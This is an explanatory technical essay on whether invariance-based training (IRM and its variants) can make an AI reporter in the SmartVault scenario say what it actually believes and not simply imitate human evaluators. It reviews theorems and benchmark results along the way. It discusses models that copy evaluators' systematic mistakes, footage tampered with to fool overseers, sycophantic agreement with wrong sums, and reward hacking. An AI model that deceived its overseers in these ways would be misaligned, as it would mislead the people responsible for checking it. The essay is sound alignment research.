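An ambiguous item can mislead even attentive people. Some annotators lack expertise or lean toward one answer, and anyone can make mistakes when tired. The study found evidence of all these influences in a dataset where several people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another.

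In the vault example, occasional slips don't violate the third premise if they are equally common in every environment. The annotators' tendencies violate it if a careful team labels one environment and a careless team labels the other, even if the thief behaves identically in both. A hidden theft is an extreme case of a difficult item. Everyone who watches makes the same mistake, so a majority vote among more people would not correct the label.

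Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones, which a model can learn. A model may still have an incentive to be honest when the mistakes are noisy. But they prove, under some technical conditions, that if the mistakes are systematic, every system that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance will simulate the evaluator. This is because copying the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. The result is stronger than the one they prove for perfect training labels, which shows only that a simulator may emerge.

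The same paper explains why developers can't avoid the problem by asking for labels that depend on the truth. Its example is a model that answers questions about the weather. If nobody measures sunshine, the developers can base the reward only on what they infer about it from temperature, rainfall and wind, so the causal diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

### Keeping only the cases people get right

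One remedy is to train only on scenes that people judge correctly, which is the baseline strategy in the 2021 ELK report. In the worked example, discarding the hidden thefts leaves 900 scenes in environment A and 700 in B. Both reporters then match every label in both environments.

After this selection, the diamond is safe in 56 percent of the remaining scenes in A and 71 percent in B. This difference doesn't help, because it doesn't affect how the labels relate to either fact or belief. The two reporters disagreed only in the discarded scenes, so cleaning the labels has produced the situation with no hidden thefts, where invariance can't be used to tell the reporters apart.

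Designers can't make this selection by asking viewers how confident they are, because a well-hidden theft produces the same footage as an honest scene and leaves viewers just as confident. Christiano and colleagues instead choose scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. This is a sensible way to get accurate labels, but it relies on the designers being right about what the weak AI and the thieves can do.

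Suppose the labels miss one hidden theft in a hundred. Environment A then has one mislabeled scene among 401 thefts, or 0.25 percent, and B has three among 203, or 1.5 percent. The simulator still matches every label, but the translator fails to match a few, at a different rate in each environment. A few labeling errors are therefore enough to make both ordinary training and invariance favor the simulator again, although this pressure is weak and might have no effect if training is limited.

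Christiano and colleagues recognize how demanding this is. In an appendix on data errors, they suggest, as a rough margin of safety, that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, the target might be one in a billion, which they think careful designers could perhaps reach.

According to comments on the forum post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, even correct answers reveal something about the person who wrote them, because a true answer can be worded in many ways and a model must predict that person's wording to get a perfect score. Yes-or-no questions avoid this difficulty. Another forum post about the same problem, *a problem and three ideas*, concerns training with both a simple labeling process and a more careful one. According to a comment there, the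 two would have to agree exactly, since otherwise a model that predicts each process's output would beat an honest model wherever the simple labels are wrong.

The ELK report's appendix offers several ways to cope with imperfect data:

- Penalize an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative. This deals with wording and close calls, but a person fooled by a hidden theft would confidently penalize the true answer.
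- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that the person can decline to judge. This could catch hidden thefts if the critic is honest and understands them.
- Look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, then check or discard them.

If these methods worked perfectly, they would remove the errors that favor the simulator, but both reporters would still fit the labels equally well. The outcome would then depend on the learning procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some equally good fits over others. Christiano and colleagues gave data errors less attention for this reason, and also because a procedure that already preferred the honest reporter could tolerate a few errors.

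### What invariance adds to true labels

The worked example makes invariance look more useful than it is. With ground-truth labels, the translator is right in every scene, while belief is wrong in 10 percent of scenes in A and 30 percent in B, so ordinary training would also choose the translator because it fits better. A student in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues makes the general point that if an available predictor has no errors, it has none in any environment. Looking for zero training error is then a reasonable way to look for invariance, though it may take data from many environments.

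Invariance makes a difference when the translator is imperfect. Suppose a probe reads the predictor's state badly enough to get the diamond's status wrong in a random quarter of scenes. Belief is wrong in only 20 percent of scenes on average, so ordinary training that had to select one of the two would select belief. But a "safe" answer from the probe is right 75 percent of the time in both environments, while a "safe" answer from belief is right 83 percent of the time in A and 62.5 percent in B, so training for invariance would select the probe. Colored MNIST has the same structure, with the digit's shape in the role of the probe and its color in the role of belief. The fourth premise assumes that actual training methods find the stable feature, which has to be tested by experiment.

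The fifth premise remains doubtful even with true labels, because a direct translator may not be the only reporter that fits them. Christiano and colleagues expected that true labels on scenes that fool viewers would favor the translator over the ordinary human simulator. They also described another rival that reasons from the footage in human concepts, but far better than any actual viewer. If it catches every theft in the training data, its answers are as stable as the translator's, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

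### Changing the observers or the outcomes

A defender of invariance might accept all this and propose environments that differ in how well the labelers can see, rather than in how often the thief hides a theft. A reporter that imitates one kind of labeler would then fail in environments where the labelers are better informed.

This rules out the simplest simulator, which reports what a viewer of the main camera would believe. Suppose the thief hides 40 percent of thefts from the main camera in both environments. People in the first environment watch only that camera, while people in the second also have a camera that reveals half of the hidden thefts. When a viewer of the main camera would believe the diamond is safe, the label is "safe" 100 percent of the time in the first environment but only 86 percent in the second. The translator also fails, because stolen diamonds are labeled "safe"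 40 percent of the time in the first environment and 20 percent in the second. The reporter that passes works out who is labeling the scene and simulates that person. It could do so easily if its input showed whether there was a second camera. If it couldn't tell, neither the translator nor the simple simulator would be invariant.

Better observers help most if the model can extrapolate from their quality. Harris and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their experiment on agreement with wrong sums, where each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. Shuffling the descriptions among the prompts removed the benefit and left a false-positive rate of 47.6 percent, so the model was using the content of the descriptions. During training, accepting a wrong sum earned a reward of 0.5 to 1.5 and rejecting it earned 1, so the truthful answer already earned more in half of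 that range.

The strict evaluator at the end of the experiment therefore continued a pattern visible in training. The corresponding pattern in the vault would require some evaluators who detect some hidden thefts, and a reporter that extends the trend to thefts none of them could detect. The experiment offers some support for the first requirement and did not test the second.

The same researchers got a similar result in a second experiment. They trained a model on politically slanted answers, each with a label naming its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An automated grader found 64.8 percent of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without the labels. The original model had scored 82 percent before the slanted training, so describing the evaluators recovered part of the loss.

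The stronger reply is to take labels from outcomes, by opening the vault and checking whether the diamond is there. This changes the direct cause of the label, which varying the viewers does not. Friedl and colleagues give a historical example of a hidden fact that became observable. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle found it in September 1846. After that, anyone with a good enough telescope could check a claim about Neptune's position by looking at the planet.

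But a good enough fake diamond would also fool the inspector. Yudkowsky anticipates this problem. A third person could watch for fake strawberries and override the button, but a capable AI could model and manipulate that person too. If no thief in the training data fools the inspector, the outcome labels in that data are ground truth, and invariance can help reject a reporter that simulates people watching the footage. But a reporter that simulates the inspector would pass the same test as the translator. The two reporters would first disagree about a fake that the inspector could not recognize.

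## How many environments are needed and what must differ between them

Suppose the designers open the vault after every scene, so that each label records what happened to the diamond. Invariance then favors the direct translator over a reporter that relies on appearances, as long as the training environments expose every unstable relation the reporter could use. A linear reporter needs more environments than there are independent spurious features. For a more flexible reporter, no fixed number is enough, because the training environments must nearly cover the conditions in which it will later be used.

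Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved both results for a simple model of the data. The label *y* is +1 or −1, with a fixed probability of each, and two groups of features depend on it:

*c* ~ N(*y*·μ, σ²), with the same μ and σ in every environment,

*s* ~ N(*y*·μₑ, σₑ²), with values that change from one environment *e* to another.

N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The features in *c* are invariant and those in *s* are spurious. The learner sees only a mixture of the two, but the mixture loses no information. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assumed unlimited data from each environment, so small samples cannot explain any failure.

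### Counting spurious features

An example of a vault with two instruments shows why the number of environments matters. Let +1 mean the diamond is safe, and suppose half the diamonds are safe. The invariant feature is a noisy reading of whatever in the predictor represents the diamond. It averages +1 for safe diamonds and −1 for stolen ones, with variance 1. The spurious features are readings from a camera and a weight sensor, also with variance 1. Thieves tamper with both instruments to different degrees in different environments.

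If a reading averages +*m* for safe diamonds and −*m* for stolen ones, with variance *v*, its best coefficient in a logistic classifier is 2*m*/*v*.

| Environment | Camera average (safe) | Sensor average (safe) | Best coefficient on camera | Best coefficient on sensor | Best coefficient on their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

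With only the first two environments, each instrument is unstable by itself but their sum looks stable, so a reporter that used the sum would satisfy IRM's constraint. That reporter would be right in 98 percent of training scenes, compared with 84 percent for one that used the invariant feature, but it would be wrong 98 percent of the time if thieves later learned to reverse both readings. A person who gave the two instruments equal weight would also judge by their sum, so the human simulator satisfies the constraint too. Adding the third environment rules it out, because no weighted combination of the two readings, including the sum, has the same best coefficient in all three.

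In general, a spurious combination passes if there are weights *p* and a number *k* such that *p*·μₑ = *k*σₑ² in every environment. The best coefficient on the combination is then 2*k* divided by the sum of the squared weights, whatever the environment. Each environment adds one equation and each spurious feature adds one adjustable weight, so once there are more environments than spurious features, the only solution, barring coincidences, is to give every spurious feature a weight of zero.

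Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in this case every linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint and uses its features at all ignores the spurious ones. With fewer environments, or an equal number, some predictor satisfies the constraint, relies on spurious features and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, provided the averages μₑ are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

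Another theorem shows that with no more environments than spurious features, a predictor can satisfy the constraint using spurious features alone. It can also make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor wherever the combination of spurious features is informative enough. The sum of the two instruments is an example.

These theorems apply to reporters only by analogy. Each independent way that appearances can differ from reality would act like one spurious feature. For example, thieves might cover the camera, leave a fake diamond or forge the sensor's log. Designers who knew of ten such methods would need at least eleven environments, and how well the methods worked would have to vary between them. Copying the same conditions into more buildings would add no new equations. A method the designers had not thought of might work equally well in every environment, and the evidence it corrupts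 would then look invariant.

A linear probe is the closest real case, if the predictor's activations are a linear mixture of the underlying features. It may take thousands of activations as input, and nobody knows how many independent spurious features they contain.

### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

The counting argument fails for nonlinear predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this by constructing a counterexample. They drew a ball around the center of each group of training examples in the space of spurious features. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but uses all the features outside them, as an ordinary ERM model does.

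When there are many spurious features, almost all the examples in a group lie at nearly the same distance from its center, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains nearly all of them. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, a ball with a radius 22 percent greater than the typical distance leaves out at most about one example in 37 trillion, by the paper's formula. During training, the predictor therefore behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor, and IRMv1's penalty on it is close to zero. But if a new environment is centered far enough from all the training ones, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

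This theorem shows that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly, but not that training would find one. A rule with a ball around each training environment looks contrived, like the reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022, which Christiano and colleagues set aside. But a less artificial reporter could have the same flaw by translating in familiar scenes and relying on the footage in unfamiliar ones.

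Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that invariance training can guarantee good results in the nonlinear case only if the training environments cover nearly all possible environments. They added that ordinary training should then do just as well.

### When the features reveal the environment

IRM requires the average label for given features to be the same in every environment where those features occur, so it does not constrain features that occur in only one.

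In the earlier vault example, thieves hid 20 percent of thefts in environment A and 60 percent in environment B. Suppose the walls are also red in A and blue in B.

| What the reporter's features record | Diamond really safe in A | Diamond really safe in B |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond looks safe | 83% | 62.5% |
| The diamond looks safe and the walls are red | 83% | Never occurs |
| The diamond looks safe and the walls are blue | Never occurs | 62.5% |

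A reporter that uses only the diamond's appearance fails the requirement. One that also uses the color of the walls passes, because it can learn a separate rule for each environment and combine the rules into a single classifier. It is wrong in 20 percent of scenes on average, compared with 25 percent for the noisy probe in the earlier example, so IRM would now prefer the reporter that uses appearance and wall color. Neither of its rules would apply in a vault with green walls.

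The same thing happens whenever the input identifies the environment. The best predictor for the pooled data is then also the best for each environment separately, so IRM's constraint does not exclude it, and a flexible enough model gets the same result as with ERM. Adding more environments does not help if each one is recognizable, since the model can learn a rule for each.

A capable predictor will often encode which environment it is in, because it has to represent the walls, the lighting, the camera and the habits of the thieves to forecast the footage. Hiding the wall color from the reporter would achieve little if the lighting also identified the environment. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because a red or green digit could have come from either training environment. Designers could imitate it by using one building throughout and changing only how often thieves tamper with the camera.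 Even then, the thieves' equipment might reveal the environment.

### Footage more convincing than any in training

If environments should share feature values during training, it also matters whether later environments contain values that never occurred in training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies this in terms of support, the set of values a feature can take. It covers the case where the invariant feature contains all the information the input has about the label, as a perfect translator's feature would if the labels were ground truth.

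In the simplest example, the invariant and spurious features are each 0 or 1. The invariant feature always equals the label, and the spurious one usually does. One possible classifier adds the invariant feature to half the spurious one and answers "safe" if the total is at least 0.75. It is right for all four combinations of values, so it makes no errors in any training environment. It therefore satisfies the IRM constraint when risk means the share of wrong answers, and even infinitely many such environments would not rule it out.

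Suppose the spurious feature measures how reassuring the footage looks, and a new theft produces footage with a value of 2. The invariant feature is 0, but the total is 1, so the classifier answers "safe". The SmartVault would be especially prone to this failure because it searches for plans whose forecast footage people would rate highly.

Ahuja and colleagues proved several results about linear classification in this setting:

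- If every combination of invariant and spurious values in later environments also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if the classifier relies partly on spurious features.
- If spurious features can take new values, both methods fail.
- If invariant features can take new values, and the training examples leave a gap between the two classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success.

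In the last case, different boundaries can separate the training examples equally well but classify examples in the gap differently. For instance, if the training data contained only diamonds on the pedestal and diamonds outside the building, it would not determine whether a diamond in a drawer inside the vault counts as "safe".

To deal with new spurious values, the paper adds an information bottleneck, which favors representations that keep only the information needed for accurate prediction. In the example with two features, the spurious one adds information without improving accuracy, so the bottleneck removes it. But when the invariant features predict the label imperfectly and a spurious feature is simpler, the bottleneck alone can select the spurious one. A reporter trained with the bottleneck would therefore also need the invariance constraint.

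Under the paper's linear assumptions, combining the two works in theory in both cases, but it was less dependable in practice. On one synthetic test where the invariant features determined the label, the combined method made almost no errors with three environments but had an average error of 43 percent with six.

### Data without environment labels

Designers may have plenty of varied data but no record of which conditions produced each example. Pooling the data does not solve the problem if something unrecorded, such as the thieves' skill, affects how far appearances can be trusted. The earlier figure of 71 percent, for how often a diamond that looks safe really is safe, assumed equal amounts of data from environments A and B. With three times as much data from A as from B, it would be 77 percent. Either figure would be right for a new vault only if thieves there hid thefts at the average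 rate in the pool. Adding scenes from the new vault would not fix this, because scenes from the other vaults would still affect the average.

A neural network might do better by inferring the thieves' skill from clues in the footage. It could then learn how much weight to give appearances in each case, though it would still rely on them. The pooling problem also disappears if the translator can match the true labels perfectly, because ordinary training then favors the translator.

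Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel tried to recover the missing environments from the data in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). Their method, EIIL, first trains an ordinary reference model. It then splits the training examples into the two groups that most strongly violate invariance for that model, and trains an invariant predictor on those groups. They showed that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. In the vault, one group would contain the scenes where appearances were accurate, and the other would contain the hidden thefts.

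This requires true labels on at least some hidden thefts. If people label the scenes and the reference model is a human simulator, the model matches every label. Scenes with the same features then always have the same label, so invariance holds however the data is divided.

True labels are not sufficient either. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes that produce the same pooled data. In the first, which is the process behind Colored MNIST, shape is the stable feature. In the second, color is 85 percent accurate in every environment, while the accuracy of shape varies between 80 and 70 percent. Under both processes, shape is 75 percent accurate and color 85 percent accurate in the pooled data, and each combination of shape, color and label is as common under one process as under the other, so no algorithm could tell from the pooled data alone which feature is stable.

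They built both versions from MNIST digits and measured accuracy in a test environment where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time:

| Method | Given environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM when shape was the stable feature but failed when color was the stable feature, because it treated whichever feature its reference model relied on as spurious. Its success with shape therefore depended on the assumption that the reference model relied on the spurious feature, which was true in that case. For a reporter, the corresponding assumption would be that ordinary training finds the human simulator first.

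Lin and colleagues also proved that any pooled data of this kind could have come from another process with different invariant features. They therefore infer the environments from extra information recorded with each example, such as its time or location. Given some technical assumptions, their method finds the invariant features if and only if two conditions hold. The extra information must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known, and every spurious feature's relation to the label must change across some division of the data based on that information.

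The time of day might qualify in the vault. An insurance claim filed after a theft would not, because it is an effect of the theft and could reveal something an imperfect translator had missed. In a test of smile detection in photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature, accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6 percent with one extra attribute to 67.3 percent with seven. IRM reached 75.0 percent when given environments based on gender.

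### Known variables and hidden ones

Two environments can be enough if the learner starts with a list of meaningful variables. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) developed a method that keeps or discards each variable. One network predicts the label from the variables it keeps. Other networks use only those variables to search for patterns in its errors within each environment, and training penalizes the predictor for any patterns they find. Gu, Fang and colleagues prove this can identify the invariant variables with as few as two environments, if those environments differ enough to reveal which variables are spurious.

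The vault with two instruments shows why selecting variables is easier. The sum of the readings passed the test in the first two environments, but a method that keeps both instruments has to use the best rule for combining them, which weights the camera at 4 and the sensor at 2 in the first environment and the reverse in the second. Keeping either instrument, or both, therefore violates invariance, so two environments are enough.

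A reporter reads activations, which are not already separated into meaningful variables. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, asked whether invariance could recover hidden variables from data that mixes them together. They allowed an unlimited number of environments, in which an experimenter could set every hidden variable to any value without interfering with the label. Even then, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error is unique but its internal variables are not. The part of the predictor that recovers the hidden variables can scramble them, and the part that computes the label can undo the scrambling, without changing any prediction.

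Requiring the second part to be linear does not solve this, because it constrains only one direction among the hidden variables. Bing and colleagues note that determining the whole representation this way would take a constraint for every dimension. One direction may be enough for a reporter that answers only the diamond question, since a robust answer does not require a full set of human concepts. But labels about the diamond would not teach the reporter to answer other questions, such as whether the guard had been bribed.

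Other researchers obtained stronger results by adding assumptions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses labels and environments as extra information and recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves that a learner can recover whole blocks of invariant hidden variables if its representation is also required to retain enough information. The variables that change across environments generally remain unrecoverable.

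### When success is guaranteed

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a guarantee that needs no invariance penalty. It assumes that the training environments are a random sample from a larger population, and that at least one available rule works reasonably well in all of them. The learner minimizes its error in the worst training environment. The number of environments it needs depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is at most about *d* log(1/α). Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way, and α is the margin by which the learner may do worse than the best rule.

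The VC dimension of a linear probe is roughly the number of activations it reads, so the bound could be thousands of environments. Dwork and colleagues show, however, that far fewer can suffice when the environments are similar. The guarantee also allows failure in a small share of the population and does not cover environments outside that population. A plan that an AI system found by searching for convincing footage would be hard to treat as a random draw from the training population.

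IRM has a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, considered all environments in which the label has the same distribution for given values of the invariant feature. They proved that an exact solution to a version of the IRM problem minimizes the worst error across all of them, including those absent from training. Apart from technical requirements, the proof for classification needs three conditions:

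- Any representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every value of the invariant feature.
- More than one label is possible for each of those values.

The last condition excludes a perfect translator, whose feature would determine the label, but allows an imperfect one like the noisy probe. The first condition assumes much of what the designers wanted to establish. Researchers have found ways to satisfy it in simple linear models, but Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for their general setting are unknown. In the vault, a single new method of tampering would violate the first condition if the evidence it corrupted had been equally reliable in every training environment.

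## How invariance methods have performed in experiments

Invariance training has clearly beaten ordinary training on tests where researchers planted the spurious feature, but its advantage has been small or absent on most natural data. One reason is that IRM's guarantees apply to exact solutions, while researchers usually train with an approximation, IRMv1. A predictor can pass IRMv1's rescaling check while relying on features that IRM would exclude.

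### Two bits in place of an image

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each Colored MNIST image to two bits. The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *X*₁ stands for the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment. *X*₂ stands for color and differs from the label with probability β, which varies across environments.

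In the original Colored MNIST, α is 0.25 and β is 0.1 or 0.2 in training. With these values, IRM and IRMv1 give the same predictor, which uses shape alone. They give different predictors when shape is more reliable. Kamath and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2 and 0.25, and solved a strict version of IRMv1 in which the penalty must be exactly zero. The table compares the predictions with the correct average label when the shape bit is +1.

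| Color bit | IRM | Strict IRMv1 | Correct, β = 0.2 | Correct, β = 0.25 | Correct, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In both training environments, the strict IRMv1 predictor is slightly too confident when shape and color agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling every prediction up would hurt when they agree and help when they disagree, and the two effects cancel exactly. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the correct predictions differ between environments.

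This predictor has a lower training loss than the one based on shape, so strict IRMv1 selects it. In a test environment where β is 0.9, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape-based predictor. Raising the penalty weight λ worsens the result here because the solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor toward one that relies more on color.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out when this happens. Let *a* = 1 − 2α and *b* = 1 − 2β, and consider predictions of the form *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂. With squared error, the penalty is zero when

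*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*ab* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*.

For this to hold in two environments with different values of *b*, the terms containing *b* must match, so 2*w*₁*w*₂*a* = *w*₂. Either *w*₂ is zero, which means ignoring color, or *w*₁ = 1/(2*a*). In the second case, *w*₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4*a*²), which is positive only if α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536.

Once these conditions hold, the equation is true for every *b*, so even infinitely many environments would not exclude the false solution. When α is 0.1, strict IRMv1 selects this solution whenever β is below 0.28 in every training environment. The logistic loss common in classification has the same problem when α is below 0.077.

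In the vault, *X*₁ could be a probe's answer and *X*₂ what a person believes. The probe imagined earlier, wrong in a quarter of scenes, would be outside the dangerous range, but a better probe, wrong in a tenth of scenes, would be inside it. The exact thresholds would not apply to the vault, because people there make mistakes in only one direction.

The false solution still gives the same yes-or-no answers as the shape-based predictor, so only its confidence is wrong. This error would matter to an owner who acts on the reporter's probabilities.

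Exact IRM can also choose a poor feature when more than one is invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features with equally stable relations to the label, one of which sometimes gives no signal. If that feature gives a signal more often in training than the other does, IRM selects it, but it is useless in environments where it almost never gives one. An alarm log might be such a feature if its entries were equally reliable in every building but some buildings recorded very few.

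### Small samples and unstable runs

Real datasets are finite, so even an invariant relation looks slightly different in each environment. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues took three environments where strict IRMv1 worked and shifted their error rates a little, for example from 0.25 to 0.245 for shape and from 0.1 to 0.105 for color. Strict IRMv1 then had only one solution, which predicted zero for every input. Ordinary IRMv1 was little affected by the shifts when λ was small, but as λ grew it abruptly switched to the same useless predictor. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

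Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, examined how IRMv1 copes with real text. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models can often guess the answer from a shortcut, such as a negation in the second sentence, which tends to accompany contradictions. They began with an artificial task, then planted misleading tokens in real sentences, and finally used shortcuts already present in the data. These are the accuracies when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer:

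| Data and shortcut | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, planted shortcut | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences, planted tokens | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, clues in the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |

IRMv1's advantage over ERM shrank as the data became more realistic, because IRMv1 removed the shortcut only partly and ERM did not rely on it entirely. IRMv1 also did no better than ERM on two separate benchmarks. Dranker and colleagues attributed this to differences between the shortcuts in those benchmarks and those in training.

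Further experiments varied the share of examples containing the shortcut, the strength of its correlation with the label, and the amount of data. IRMv1 tended to do better than ERM when all three were high, and lost its advantage when any of them fell. Results also varied with the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and other random choices in training. In some runs with less data, accuracy fell to near chance even on the training set.

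The vault would meet two of these conditions, since every scene looks either safe or unsafe and appearances usually match the facts. Getting as much data would be harder. The experiment with clues in the second sentence used about 305,000 training examples, and to get ground-truth labels for that many, designers would have to open the vault each time.

### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

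*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing invariance methods on image classification. According to Dranker and colleagues' summary, empirical risk minimization (ERM) outperformed every other algorithm after careful tuning and model selection.

Model selection matters because researchers train many versions of a model and must choose one without seeing the test environment. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) followed DomainBed's procedure on Colored MNIST, choosing models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In the environment where color predicted the label correctly only 10 percent of the time, IRMv1 scored 9.9 percent and ERM 10.0 percent. IRM had scored far higher in the 2019 experiment, but Kamath and colleagues point out that the experimenters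 had chosen its settings partly by performance on the test environment.

Kamath and colleagues also trained 100 networks per method with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, networks trained with IRMv1 usually had much lower test loss than those trained with ERM. But the network that scored best on IRMv1's training objective did worse on the test than a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 can produce good models, but its training objective is not a reliable way to pick them out. To choose among reporters, the vault's designers would need true answers about scenes that mislead people in ways absent from training, and those scenes would themselves be valuable training data.

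More recent results show a similar divide between planted and natural variation. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) tested several methods with a standard image network. The datasets included Colored FashionMNIST, which adds misleading colors to pictures of clothing; PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

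| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with their variance penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

Almost all the benefit over ERM comes from the two datasets with planted colors. Averaged across PACS and VLCS, ERM scores 67.2 percent, IRMv1 67.0 percent and the improved version 67.2 percent.

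Yoshida and Slavakis also proved that if a model's total training loss is at most δ, its squared gradient in each environment is at most 2*L*δ, where *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change. This helps explain why large networks are difficult for IRMv1, since a network that fits the training data almost perfectly has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. A human simulator that matches every human-judged label would have almost no penalty for this reason too.

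The proposed remedy is to measure the gradient for each example before averaging, then penalize differences between environments or concentrate on the worst case, as in REx. It helped most in a small regression problem with two fairly similar environments, where the worst-case version cut the error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were even more similar, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01.

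### Repairs to the penalty

Chen and colleagues showed that no weighting of loss against penalty would make IRMv1 select the shape-based predictor in Kamath's example, because the false solution has zero penalty and a lower training loss. They added the V-REx penalty, which penalizes unequal losses across environments. The false solution's loss is 0.15 in one training environment and 0.17 in the other, while the shape-based predictor's is 0.18 in both, so V-REx penalizes only the false solution. They proved that, in the two-bit problem, the predictors for which both penalties are zero are exactly those that true IRM allows.

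Their method, Pareto IRM, adjusts the weights of the three objectives during training. On an image version of Kamath's example, where the best possible accuracy was 90 percent, it reached 83.7 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for IRMv1 and 73.3 percent for ERM. V-REx, which requires equal errors across environments, reached 82.9 percent alone, so most of the improvement came from that requirement. As the earlier regression problem showed, requiring equal errors can exclude the causal rule when some environments are noisier than others.

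Pareto IRM also had some success on natural data. On six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic changes in data, its average rank was 2.17, the best of nine methods, compared with 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1. In classifying online comments, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 75.2 percent, while ERM's was 56.0 percent. ERM still did better on two of the six datasets, including one of wildlife photographs.

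IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a method called MRI, which instead requires the average output for a given label to be the same, much as Wang and Veitch recommended for problems where the label causes the input. The practical version compares the average of prediction times label across environments. In the two-bit problem, this average is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, which is the same for different values of *b* only if *w*₂ is zero, so the false solution disappears.

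On another Colored MNIST problem with α at 0.1, MRI had a test loss of 0.29, close to the 0.24 that ERM achieved when color carried no information in training. IRMv1, trained with the same optimization method as MRI, had a loss of 0.47. MRI and IRMv1 had almost the same accuracy, 90 and 91 percent, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference in loss.

Unlike IRM, MRI requires both the labels and the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment. In the vault example, the diamond would have to be safe equally often in every environment. Huh and Baidya found no significant improvement from MRI over ERM on VLCS or on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from different locations.

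Wald, Feder, Greenfeld and Shalit (2021) sought invariance by adding a calibration penalty to ERM. Yoshida and Slavakis report that this can improve performance in new environments. In their own measurements, IRMv1 reduced the calibration error on Colored MNIST from ERM's 57.9 to 10.4, but had a slightly higher error than ERM on both PACS and VLCS.

### Reward models that ignore length and stock phrases

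Researchers have recently applied related ideas to reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers and then score a language model's output during training. A reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers. The language model can then raise its score by making its answers longer or more flattering without making them better, which is called reward hacking.

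*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

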